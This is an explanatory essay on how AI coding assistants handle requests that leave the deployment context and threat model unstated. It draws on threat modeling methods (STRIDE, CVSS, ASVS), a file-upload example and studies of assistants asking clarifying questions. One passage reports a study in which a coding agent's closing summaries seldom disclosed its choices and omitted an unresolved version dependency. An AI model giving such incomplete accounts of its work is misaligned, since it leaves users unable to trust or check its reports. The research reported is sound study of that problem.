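# How coding assistants should act when the threat model is unstated

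## Why the same code can be safe in one place and unsafe in another

An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, is a program built on a large language model that writes and edits software in response to requests in ordinary language. A typical request describes what the code should do, such as save a file, send an email or look up a customer. It seldom specifies where the code will run, who will be able to reach it, or which of its inputs come from strangers. The code's security depends on those facts, so the assistant often has to choose between finding them out and acting without them. An *underspecified request* is one that leaves out information the right result depends on.

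The same flaw in SQLite, a database engine that other programs embed to store their data, can be harmless in one application and serious in another. Outsiders have reported dozens of SQLite flaws as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. SQLite's developers answer that every one of these flaws needs an attacker who can either run arbitrary commands in SQL, the database's query language, or get the application to open a malicious database file. In most applications the SQL comes from the application itself, and the flaw does no harm. It can be serious in Chrome and Safari, which the developers name as the main exception because these browsers let anonymous web pages run SQL. The developers have an interest in playing down bugs in their own product, and they concede that a careless application can let an outsider slip SQL into it, but they are right that the danger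 depends on who can reach the bug.

### Four terms

A *threat model* is a statement of what the builders of a system want to protect, from whom, and which parts of the system they trust. In its glossary entry *threat modeling*, the US standards agency NIST describes producing one as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote theirs down in 2026. Willy Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation*, the patch that proposed it, that people were running automated bug-finding tools over the kernel and filing ordinary bugs as security reports.

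*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, commits the kernel to keeping one ordinary user out of another's files, memory and network traffic. It assumes that the hardware meets its specification and that the administrator can be trusted. Therefore, nothing that the all-powerful root account does counts as a vulnerability. Neither does a crash caused by mounting a maliciously crafted disk image, since mounting is a privileged operation and the administrator is responsible for the disks. Someone who plugs in memory sticks found in a car park might want a stricter rule. The document allows for this by noting that the makers of Linux distributions have their own threat models and ship the same kernel with different settings.

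A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Microsoft calls a separation between code and data with different levels of trust a "security boundary", and its examples in Windows include the boundary between two users of a machine and the one between a web site and the browser. Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modeling, wrote in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog that he would normally call such a separation a trust boundary. He now says just "boundary" because some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant, as he explains in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* on the same blog.

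Microsoft usually issues a security update only for a flaw that breaks a security boundary or a security feature, which rules out many reports. *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Raymond Chen, 2026) describes a report that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by editing certain settings, which only an administrator can edit. Chen compared the complaint to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside.

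The *deployment context* is where the code will run, who can reach it and what data it will handle. It determines where the trust boundaries lie, and sometimes whether there are any. *Hardening* means adding checks, limits or restrictions so that code withstands attack. It helps most at a trust boundary. Elsewhere it may still limit the damage when something else fails, but the kernel's developers class a bypass of a hardening measure as a weakness, not a vulnerability, if it gives an attacker nothing further. Hardening also has drawbacks, and Shostack discusses reduced speed and flexibility among the drawbacks of boundaries.

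### One request, three deployments

Take a user who asks for "a function that saves an uploaded file and returns a link". The shortest working answer in Python runs to four lines:

```python
def save_upload(name, data):
    with open("uploads/" + name, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
    return "/uploads/" + name
```

This code does what the user asked, but whether it is safe depends on who supplies `name` and `data` and who opens the link. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, lists the threats and the standard precautions, and advises fitting the precautions to the needs of the service. For three plausible deployments, that works out roughly as follows.

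| Check | Script on the user's own laptop | Employee tool behind a company login | Public site with open sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names that the program generates | Only to avoid accidental overwriting | Yes | Yes |
| Login and permission to upload | No | Yes | Yes, with limits per account |
| Permission check when someone opens the link | No | Yes, file by file | Yes, unless the site publishes files to everyone |
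| Protection against forged requests from other sites | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size limit | No | A generous one | A strict one that counts the size after decompression |
| List of allowed file types | No | If colleagues open the files in a browser | Yes |
| Storage outside the folders that the web server publishes | No | Yes | Yes, preferably on another host |
| Malware scan | No | If files come from outside the company | Yes |
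| Way to report illegal content | No | No | Yes |

On the laptop, one person names the file, owns the folder and opens the link. If they name a file `../notes.txt`, the function writes outside the uploads folder and overwrites a file in the parent folder. On a server, this is a well-known vulnerability called path traversal. Here the user could have overwritten the file with any text editor, so, as with someone already inside Chen's door, the bug gives them no new access. The code still needs ordinary care, because saving a second picture called `photo.jpg` silently destroys the first. Small changes could also make the code unsafe. The script might run as a small web server that answers any machine on the same café Wi-Fi, or it might unpack files that other people sent. Either change would create a trust boundary, even if the wording of the request stayed the same.

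When the function runs on a company server, the file name comes from someone else's machine, and the server may have permission to write to files that no employee should touch, including its own code. Path traversal then becomes a real attack, which the server can prevent by generating the file name itself. A login keeps strangers out only where the server enforces it. A link that points directly into a published folder can bypass the login, so anyone who obtains the address can read the file. A login also establishes who someone is, not what they may see, so if the personnel department uploads the salary list, the link needs its own permission check.

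Employees also upload files that come from outside the company. A recruiter uploads applicants' CVs, for example, and OWASP uses a careers form as its example of a route for phishing. An uploaded HTML file can run a script in the browser of any colleague who opens it, with that colleague's access. A malicious web page can also make a logged-in employee's browser upload a file without the employee noticing, an attack called cross-site request forgery. It is debatable how many of these risks need a check. A small firm whose laptops all run a virus scanner might reasonably do without a second one on the server, and engineers will disagree about file type restrictions.

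On the public site, requiring a login offers much less protection, because an attacker can open an account in a minute. Suppose the attacker uploads a program called `page.php` and the web server executes PHP files in the upload folder. The function returns the link, the attacker opens it, and the server runs the program. OWASP's *Unrestricted File Upload*, an archived page from 2018, explains that many attacks begin by getting code onto the target, after which the attacker needs only a way to execute it. On a server like this one, the four-line function gives the attacker both. OWASP lists complete system takeover among the possible consequences.

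This is the reason for the advice to store uploads outside the published folders, use a small piece of code to translate an identifier into a file, and accept only listed file types. A filter that merely looks for `.jpg` lets `photo.jpg.php` through. The uploader supplies the Content-Type header, which states the file's type, and can write anything in it. The opening bytes of a file normally identify its format, but an attacker can fake those too, so OWASP recommends checking them only in combination with other checks. Size limits need to account for small ZIP archives that can expand until they fill the disk. Repeated downloads of a large file can exhaust the server, and whoever runs the site becomes the host of any illegal or copyrighted material people upload.

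The public version would suit the laptop poorly. It would refuse file types that the user needs and require a second host and a malware scanner to stop an attacker who would already have to be at the keyboard. Using the laptop version on the public site could let an attacker take control of the server.

### What vulnerable functions depend on

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how often a reader could tell from a function alone that it was vulnerable. Of the 81 papers they surveyed on machine-learning vulnerability detectors, 88% framed the task as a yes-or-no verdict on a single function. They drew 300 functions labelled as vulnerable from three widely used datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading them together with the patches that had changed them. The two researchers judged that only 151 were the source of a real vulnerability,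 and that in none of these was the function's own code enough to establish the flaw. Working independently, they had reached the same verdict on 98% of the functions.

One of their examples, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, is a function that divides the size of an input by a number called `num_splits`. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The function doesn't rule out zero, but its code alone doesn't show whether zero can ever reach it, because every piece of code that calls the function might check the number first.

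Of the 151 functions, 73 depended in this way on what another function did, and 64 on the arguments that callers passed in. Nine depended on global variables or build settings, three on type declarations, and two on the environment in which the program ran. Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled as secure, tried to invent a reasonable surrounding program in which each would create a vulnerability, and succeeded for 82.

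These figures come mostly from C functions, where memory errors are common, and "context" here chiefly means other code in the same program. Only the two cases that depended on the execution environment come close to deployment context in the sense used above. The study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a function alone is not enough to judge whether it is safe, and that much of the missing information is elsewhere in the project, where an assistant with access to the files might find it. It doesn't support the idea that an assistant must know about logins and sign-ups before it can judge most code. Deployment context can still matter, because even if the callers let zero reach `num_splits`, whether that makes an attack possible or is merely a bug depends on whether a stranger can choose the number.

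*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a later example, a one-line fix to the MariaDB database. A function had always reported that an expression was constant, and the fix made it check first. The old line looks harmless, but the query optimizer, a distant part of the program, relied on the result it returned and crashed when that result was wrong.

Some code, however, is unsafe wherever it runs. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a tool that infers a developer's assumptions and reports when they fail. The tool correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. One was in PublicCMS, a system for managing web sites, where the function that cancels a payment checked the payment's status and which site it belonged to, but not whether the user owned it. Liu and Böhme class the assumption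 behind this error as unsafe in any context. Another function in their sample, which handles sign-in for PolarLearn, gave the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password so that outsiders could not discover who had an account. It was reasonable to assume that identical errors would hide this, but the function did extra work when the account existed, so an attacker who could measure response times could still tell the cases apart. A coding assistant can avoid the PublicCMS error without knowing anything about the deployment, but how much the PolarLearn delay matters depends on who can reach the sign-in page.

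### What people put in their requests

If users supplied the missing facts, an assistant would have little to decide. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined what people write in practice, using WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT wrote code in 82,843 of them.

An ordinary random-number call is fine for rolling dice in a game but unsafe for generating a password, because an attacker who can predict the generator's output can predict the password. The researchers found 3,032 conversations whose code used random numbers, ran detection rules over them and reviewed the hits by hand. They identified 17 cases of weak randomness in a security-sensitive use, 15 in Java and two in Python, or about half a percent, though the rules may have missed some. A tool that flagged every ordinary random-number call would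 have raised many false alarms to catch those 17. Context also matters for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to match text. The researchers' scanners flagged about 29% of them as open to an input that makes the matching extremely slow, but the researchers warn that this overstates the danger, since a slow pattern is harmless if no untrusted input reaches it.

Users almost never asked about security in their follow-up requests. Khanmohammadi and colleagues took 1,214 English-language conversations in which a scanner had flagged the generated code, and used a classifier to sort the users' follow-up requests by intent. It put six of them under secure coding. Automatic classifiers miss nuance, as the team acknowledges, and a user who has seen no warning has little reason to ask about security.

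About three quarters of the conversations with code involved versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest involved early versions of GPT-4. These models are long out of date, so the collection is evidence about what users request, but not about how often current models write vulnerable code when nobody mentions security.

Newer studies suggest that the requests have not changed much. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them complete security-relevant tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, not even the engineers who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The sample was small and partly recruited through participants' referrals, but ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*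 (2026), participants using GitHub Copilot knew that the researchers would judge their code on security as well as function, yet only seven of at least 38 mentioned security in their prompts.

These counts cover only mentions of security, and a request can give deployment context without mentioning security. A user who writes "for our intranet", for example, gives a good deal of information about who can reach an upload function. The studies therefore don't measure how often users leave out the deployment context, though they make it unlikely that many users include a threat model in a request.

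### Four policies

An assistant that receives only the upload request can follow one of four policies. It can ask a clarifying question, such as who will be able to reach the function, before it writes any code. It can assume hostile conditions and write the version for the public site unless told otherwise. It can write the code based on its best guess and state its assumptions in a short note, for instance that only the user will run it. Or it can write what the user asked for and rely on the user, the organization's rules or a later review to decide how much protection the code needs.

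## How security engineers deal with missing information

Security engineers often have to judge a system while parts of its design are undecided and the people who know the rest work in another department. Their usual method is threat modeling. *What is threat modeling?*, a section of the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, summarizes it in four questions. The people responsible for a system ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they are going to do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. The questions come from Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, whose *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) omits "enough" from the last one.

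### The upload request, question by question

The engineer needs a description of the system to answer the first question. *What is Threat Modeling?*, from an Open University course on privacy, has analysts start by gathering diagrams, requirements and design documents. Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin lists what they should identify, including users, active components, data and trust boundaries.

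Engineers usually draw this as a *data-flow diagram*. It shows the people and outside systems that use the software (external entities), the programs that handle data (processes), the places where data is stored (data stores), and the data flows between them. Suppose the upload function belongs to the employee tool. In the diagram below, each element the engineer had to guess has a question mark beside it.

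```
        browsers        |               company server
                        |
employee (?)  --file--> | web application (?) --file--> uploads folder (?)
employee      <--link-- | web application
colleague (?) --link--> | web application     <--file-- uploads folder
colleague     <--file-- | web application
```

The vertical line in the diagram is the trust boundary. The request mentioned only a file and a link, and the engineer assumed the rest: employees upload the files, colleagues open the links, a single web application receives and serves the files, and nobody can reach the folder except through that application.

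To answer the second question, many engineers use STRIDE, a Microsoft method whose name is an acronym for six types of threat. Applying each type to the employee tool reveals something the user did not mention.

| Type of threat | Example in the employee tool | Fact missing from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as another person or program | An outsider uploads a fake invoice in an employee's name | Whether the company login covers this server |
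| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | An employee replaces a colleague's file by uploading one with the same name | Whether anyone should be able to replace a file |
| Repudiation: denying an action | An employee uploads a forged receipt and later denies it | Whether the company will ever need proof of who uploaded what |
| Information disclosure: seeing private data | Someone guesses the link to the salary list | How sensitive the files are and who may read each one |
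| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | One enormous upload fills the disk | How large a legitimate file can be, and what else uses the disk |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining access that the system normally protects | An uploaded program runs with the server's own access | Whether the server executes files in this folder, and what its account can reach |

STRIDE also specifies which threats to check for in each part of a diagram (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, 2013). The analyst checks external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six types of threat. The diagram above has two people, one application, one folder and six flows, so the analyst has 31 combinations to consider for a four-line function. Each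 combination then leads to a list of more specific threats.

The third question is what to do about the threats, which depends partly on what security measures the company already has. For the forged receipt, the engineer could log every upload or decide that the threat doesn't matter. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, point out that both choices rest on an assumption. Logging helps only if nobody can alter the log, and ignoring the threat makes sense only if employees are trustworthy or have no reason to lie. The request contains no information about either assumption, and the company may already log every upload somewhere else.

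To answer the fourth question, someone has to check the result, for example by copying a link, logging out and seeing whether the file still opens. They would have to do this on the server where the tool will run, which the request did not identify.

### Assumptions, written and unwritten

Analysts who lack a fact usually assume one, and it is good practice to write the assumption down. Van Landuyt and Joosen collected 640 written assumptions from 96 STRIDE models of one system, an online service that produces and delivers invoices and payslips. Ninety-one of the models came from master's students and five from experts. The students, who knew the service well from a course project, worked on paper for two and a half hours and considered only the first four STRIDE types.

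Most of the assumptions reduced the work by ruling out threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen classified 351 of the students' 602 assumptions and 28 of the experts' 38 this way. One participant assumed that data flows inside the system stayed on a local network, and so did not consider tampering with them. The researchers concede that the time limit may have encouraged such assumptions, but argue that analysts in industry are short of time too.

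For about 69% of their 640 assumptions, the participants recorded only a condition, such as that passwords are encrypted, and not the threats it affected. They gave both the condition and its consequence for only 26%. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both, because if an assumption turns out to be false, someone has to work out which threats the analyst dismissed based on it. Few assumptions were about people. Only about 9% referred to an attacker, even indirectly, and about 12% to whether an outside party could be trusted.

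The researchers judged 40 of the assumptions (6%) implausible, counting only clear cases. These 40 came from a quarter of the participants. One student, for example, assumed that payslips and invoices contain nothing very sensitive. A wrong assumption like this can leave a serious gap even if the analyst is right about nearly everything else.

Van Landuyt and Joosen describe Shostack's template for recording assumptions, which has fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to talk to, and who is following up. An entry for the employee tool might read as follows.

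> We assume the company login covers the address from which people download files. If it doesn't, anyone with a link can read the file. The developer of the upload tool will follow up with the web server's administrator before launch.

A reader can learn from an entry like this what to check and why. The analyst can write it in perhaps a minute, but only if they have noticed that they are making the assumption.

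Scandariato and colleagues saw analysts overlook missing information when they asked four teams of students to specify how an online newspaper system should establish who its users are and what each may do. All four teams assumed some kind of login existed, and none defined "authenticated customer". After a STRIDE analysis of the same system, the teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords and expiring sessions, and they often considered how the system should prove its identity to customers. STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement, because there were only four teams and they had spent many more hours on the system by then.

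### Levels, worst cases and published trust

Engineers can also proceed without settling every fact by sorting applications into a few classes and attaching requirements to each. The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), OWASP's catalogue of security requirements for web applications, has three such levels. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, level 1 of the current version 5.0 is a minimum for any web application and contains about 20% of the requirements. Level 2 adds roughly another 50% and suits most business applications. In OWASP's *ASVS requirements*, which covers the older version 4.0.3, level 3 is for applications where high value or safety is at stake. Yardeni (2026), in slides for the NDC Security conference, describes the levels in version 5 as relative and based on risk.

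The employee tool would probably belong at level 2. The standard has a chapter on file handling, which OWASP's index of its cheat sheets divides into documentation, upload and content, storage, and download. Choosing a level tells the engineer which of those requirements apply, so one judgment about what is at stake replaces many smaller ones. Someone still has to make that judgment, and it doesn't settle every question. For example, a standard can require a permission check on the salary list, but only the company knows who should have access.

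Analysts who rate the severity of vulnerabilities follow a different rule. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. An analyst scoring a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs reuse, can't know what all those programs do with it. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains the system, tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case and, where possible, to state the assumption.

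FIRST gives an example similar to the upload function, in which a flaw in an image conversion library lets a malicious image do harm. Many programs accept images from strangers over a network, and some will pass them to the library unchecked, so the analyst should assume an attack over the network and explain that assumption in the summary. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the analyst should assume high ones. Whoever builds the library into a product then scores the flaw again for that product. The flaw gets a "local" attack vector in a program that opens only local files, and a score of 0 in one that never calls the faulty function.

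The CVSS Special Interest Group's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that "reasonable" means a plausible, high-impact scenario in line with how people typically deploy the product, which need not be the worst scenario anyone can imagine. Knowing how the product is deployed doesn't always change the score much. In one of the group's examples, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a device scores 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and making it reachable only from its own console lowers it to 8.6. The group also recommends verifying that such protections work before adjusting the score.

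The CVSS rule of assuming the worst when information is missing suits scoring because a score is easy to revise. A pessimistic score may lead a company to patch in a hurry, but the software works as before. Pessimistic code is harder to undo and may get in users' way, for example when an upload tool rejects a file they need. The rule therefore only partly supports *secure defaults*, the protective choices that apply when nobody has said otherwise.

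Some projects publish what they trust. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser and powers many web servers. Its maintainers can't know what users will build with it, so Node.js' *Security* lists what the project trusts and what it doesn't. The project does not trust data from network connections that Node.js processes before passing it to the application. If a malformed web request can make Node.js itself misbehave, that is a vulnerability in Node.js. The project does trust the operating system and the code that the developer asks Node.js to run, including every package the developer has installed. It also trusts whatever input that code passes to Node.js, so the application is responsible for checking that input.

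If someone wrote the upload function for Node.js, this policy would settle part of the threat model. The developer could rely on Node.js to read the incoming request correctly but would have to check the file name, because Node.js trusts the application to pass it a sensible one. The policy can't specify who will use the upload tool.

Node.js maintainers evaluate all reports on HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, against the project's threat model. For example, they reject a report that depends on a malicious third-party package because they count installed packages as trusted code. More JavaScript projects are adopting threat models. The OpenJS Foundation announced in *OpenJS security update Oct 2025* (2025) that Lodash, a widely used library, had adopted one, following Express and Webpack. A published threat model can give a coding assistant some of the guidance it would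 otherwise get from an instruction file, where maintainers tell the assistant how to behave.

### How well threat modeling works

Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats STRIDE finds and misses. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analyzed the online newspaper system, which at that stage had no login, permission checks, logging or encryption of network traffic. The teams had about 50 pages of documentation and ten days, and spent an average of 25 hours each. Two security experts decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system and then marked the reports.

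On average, 81% of the threats that the teams reported were correct, but the teams found only 36% of the threats that applied. They identified 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The researchers had the impression that the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. Even so, the students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

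In a third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system that had logins and permission checks. They did slightly worse, with 76% of their threats correct and 31% of the applicable threats found. The experts measured completeness against a catalogue, so the 31% doesn't show how many of the missed threats would have led to a successful attack. Still, the teams had the catalogue and missed about two thirds of the applicable threats, which suggests that the method works poorly for beginners.

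A field study in New York had a better result. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They taught Center of Gravity rather than STRIDE. In this military planning technique, analysts identify the asset on which everything else depends and work out what could disable it. After an hour's class, each employee applied it to their own job and produced a defense plan, in 37 minutes on average.

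Two of the organization's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified in them, though they rated eight of those only "somewhat likely" to do so. They considered 16 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 employees reported that they had made the method part of their routine. Over 120 days, measures from the plans blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts, and led staff to fix three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

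The organization put these measures in places it had not been watching, so Stevens and colleagues have good reason to credit the measures with blocking the attacks. It is less clear that threat modeling deserves the credit. The study had no comparison group, and the participants, who averaged nearly 15 years' experience in information technology and security, might have come up with much the same plans if they had simply been given two free hours to think about their weak points. The evidence from elsewhere is patchy too. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), earlier studies either were inconclusive on some measures of performance or did not consider human factors.

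The two studies suggest that knowledge of the system may well matter more than the method, but they used different methods and measured different things. The New York study included no count of the threats that the employees overlooked.

### An assistant with seconds and one user

Most threat modeling methods assume that the analyst can find out how the system works. Shostack (2025), in *Who Are "We"?*, compares the techniques available to a system's creators with those available to outsiders, such as scientists, consumers comparing products, or people analyzing a system that a government is introducing. Outsiders have different information, skills and choices. A coding assistant writes the code and can change the design, as a creator can, but unless it learns more from the user or the project's files, it knows about as much about the deployment as an outsider.

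A coding assistant can easily use the four questions and the STRIDE types, since it can work through 31 combinations in seconds. It may do this better than the students did, because a program doesn't get tired during a long checklist. But neither study tested software, and some of the students' errors came from misreading the assumptions they were given, which a program can also do.

Going through the types also helps an assistant tell which missing facts it needs. If the upload function gives each file a long random name, nobody can overwrite a colleague's file by accident or guess the link to the salary list. The assistant can add this in a line or two without knowing anything about the company. But it does need to know whether everyone in the company may read the salary list and whether the server's login covers downloads, so these facts are worth looking for in the project, asking about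 or stating as assumptions.

The conversation is much harder to reproduce. The Manifesto puts people and collaboration ahead of tools and recommends bringing together people with varied viewpoints. For the employee tool, that might mean the developer, the server's administrator and someone from the personnel department. An assistant can usually ask only the developer, who may not know how the administrator has set up the server. The New York participants could answer many such questions themselves, because they were analyzing their own jobs.

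Following up on assumptions is also difficult. An assistant can fill in most of Shostack's template, including the impact if an assumption is wrong, but it can rarely name the person who will follow up, and it may not be there when the deployment changes. People who receive a worst-case CVSS score are supposed to know to revise it for their own systems, but a developer who pastes in an upload function may not know that it depends on an assumption about the login.

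## The case for asking the user first

The case for asking first starts from the fact that the person who requested the upload function probably knows where it will run, and the assistant doesn't. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) compares asking a clarifying question to pair programming. The usual alternative is a longer, more detailed request, but the paper points out that the user then has to guess which details the assistant needs.

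A guess also hides the choice from the user. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) examined the closing messages that Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote after making 40 small changes to six Python projects. The messages mentioned 70 decisions, but only about 3% of these mentions covered what the request had left open, what Claude Code did about it, and what else it could have done.

In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent made the change and updated the documentation. But Brotli support needs version 1.25 of another library, and Requests still accepted version 1.21.1, so someone with an old version could read that Brotli works and find that it doesn't. The request didn't specify whether to raise the minimum version, and the agent didn't raise the question in its report. An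 honest note there would also have revealed the choice, so this evidence supports telling the user at least as much as asking them.

Asking first can also save the agent from redoing work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at step two would have prevented this. Users do tire of questions and can't always answer them, but these drawbacks seem small for longer jobs. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

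Missing information coincides with many failures. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, each with six models, on 163 real bug fixes and feature requests from existing projects. The requests averaged about 300 words, yet each left four or five necessary points unstated. The agents completed 31.5% of the tasks. The main bottleneck was failure to work out an unstated requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs. The study shows how much there is to ask about, but it doesn't measure how much asking would help, because the agents had to recover the missing points from the project's files.

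### How an assistant can tell that something is missing

The easiest method is to have the model judge the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the goal leaves open. A rating of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model must ask. This takes very little compute, but a model that misses a gap in the request will rate it as clear.

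*ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes an early system that relies less on the model to judge whether a request is ambiguous. It writes several programs from the same request, runs them on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, the request may allow more than one reading, and the system asks the user about the difference. Suppose it wrote five versions of the upload function and gave each two pictures called `photo.jpg`. If some versions overwrote the first picture and others kept both, the system would ask how to handle duplicate names. The developers tested it using GPT-4 and ten participants, then switched to simulated answers because tests with people were expensive and hard to reproduce.

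The method can fail in two ways. Programs may disagree because one of them has a bug, and the question then wastes the user's time. They may also agree because the model made the same assumption every time. If all five versions are written for a laptop, comparing them won't reveal that assumption.

CONTRA, from October 2026, begins with questions and uses programs to filter them.

1. The assistant lists possible questions in several rounds, usually until two rounds in a row add nothing new, and writes two plausible answers to each.
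2. It drops questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. Before dropping a question as answered, it has to cite the words that answer it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It runs all six on at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers. An output counts only if two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so a single bug can't decide the result. The question survives if the two groups produce different outputs for at least one input.
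4. It asks one of the surviving questions, reads the reply, and reconsiders which of the others it still needs. In the experiments it could ask at most five.

The question about duplicate names would pass the test, because uploading `photo.jpg` twice leaves one file under one answer and two files under the other. This process takes a lot of computing. A faster variant, which tests a question only when the assistant is about to ask it, cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it found the missing details much less reliably.

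### How often assistants find the gap

The same group tested CONTRA on a benchmark it had already built, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which started from public programming problems with hidden tests. Two doctoral students deleted one to three necessary details from each problem to make 419 incomplete tasks. A model could write the program or ask one question. If the question matched a deleted detail, the model received that detail. Otherwise it received a stock reply that the point was not ambiguous.

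Most of the models asked too few questions. The tasks needed about 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, and 0.24 with extended reasoning. GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were about the wrong thing. On tasks with two missing details, no model found both more than 8% of the time. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the incomplete ones, even though it could have asked for the missing details.

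The main score rewards early questions. A question that finds a missing detail on turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the benchmark divides the total by the best total possible. For a task with one missing detail, a model scores 1 if its first question finds the detail and 0.63 if its second does. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest average, 0.30.

Newer models also miss most of the gaps. Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and added 80 complete tasks that needed no questions. The table gives averages over the four models.

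| Method | Share of questions that found a missing detail | Share of missing details found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the model to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Second agent that reviews whether to ask | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA is clearly the best of the four, but it still missed more than 60% of the details. Even questions that were correct by the benchmark's standards had little effect on the finished code. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found more than twice as many missing details as the plain prompt did, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. A capable model may guess most of these details correctly, or it may have seen the original problems in training, a risk the group acknowledges for the benchmark.

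*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports much better results. It tested eleven agents on three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming problems: one with the goal removed, one with technical conditions removed, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one. In a single reply, GPT5-Coder's questions covered 87% of the key points about what the user wanted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's covered 85%. Over a longer conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical conditions in an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns.

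The most likely reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 does so well here and so badly on ClarifyCodeBench is that ClarEval evaluates the questions in an agent's reply, while on ClarifyCodeBench the model could simply write the program. The two benchmarks also use different scores, and a request with no goal is easier to recognize as incomplete than one that lacks a rule for breaking ties. If the first explanation is right, the models were reasonably good at writing questions but bad at noticing when they needed to ask one. Training can help with this. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), a model trained on examples of when to ask reached a good-question rate of about 52%, more than double that of the baseline models.

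### What agents gain from asking

A wrong guess on a short programming problem leaves little to redo. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer jobs, such as office tasks and repairs to large code bases. They took tasks that agents could already handle at least in part and removed information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. Then they ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. Agents always failed on some of the 285 variants and reliably filled the gap themselves on others. Running agents is a better test of whether a gap matters than asking someone to read the request.

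In the code-repair tasks, the results varied with how much each model asked. GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the incomplete tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it could question a simulated user, it asked in 81% of its attempts and solved 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In a separate set of tasks that used software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78% when it could ask questions, but it had solved all of them when nothing was missing.

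Vague wording, such as "the file" without saying which, could be harder for agents than a complete omission, because it often led them to make a wrong assumption confidently. The upload request likewise gives no sign that anything is missing.

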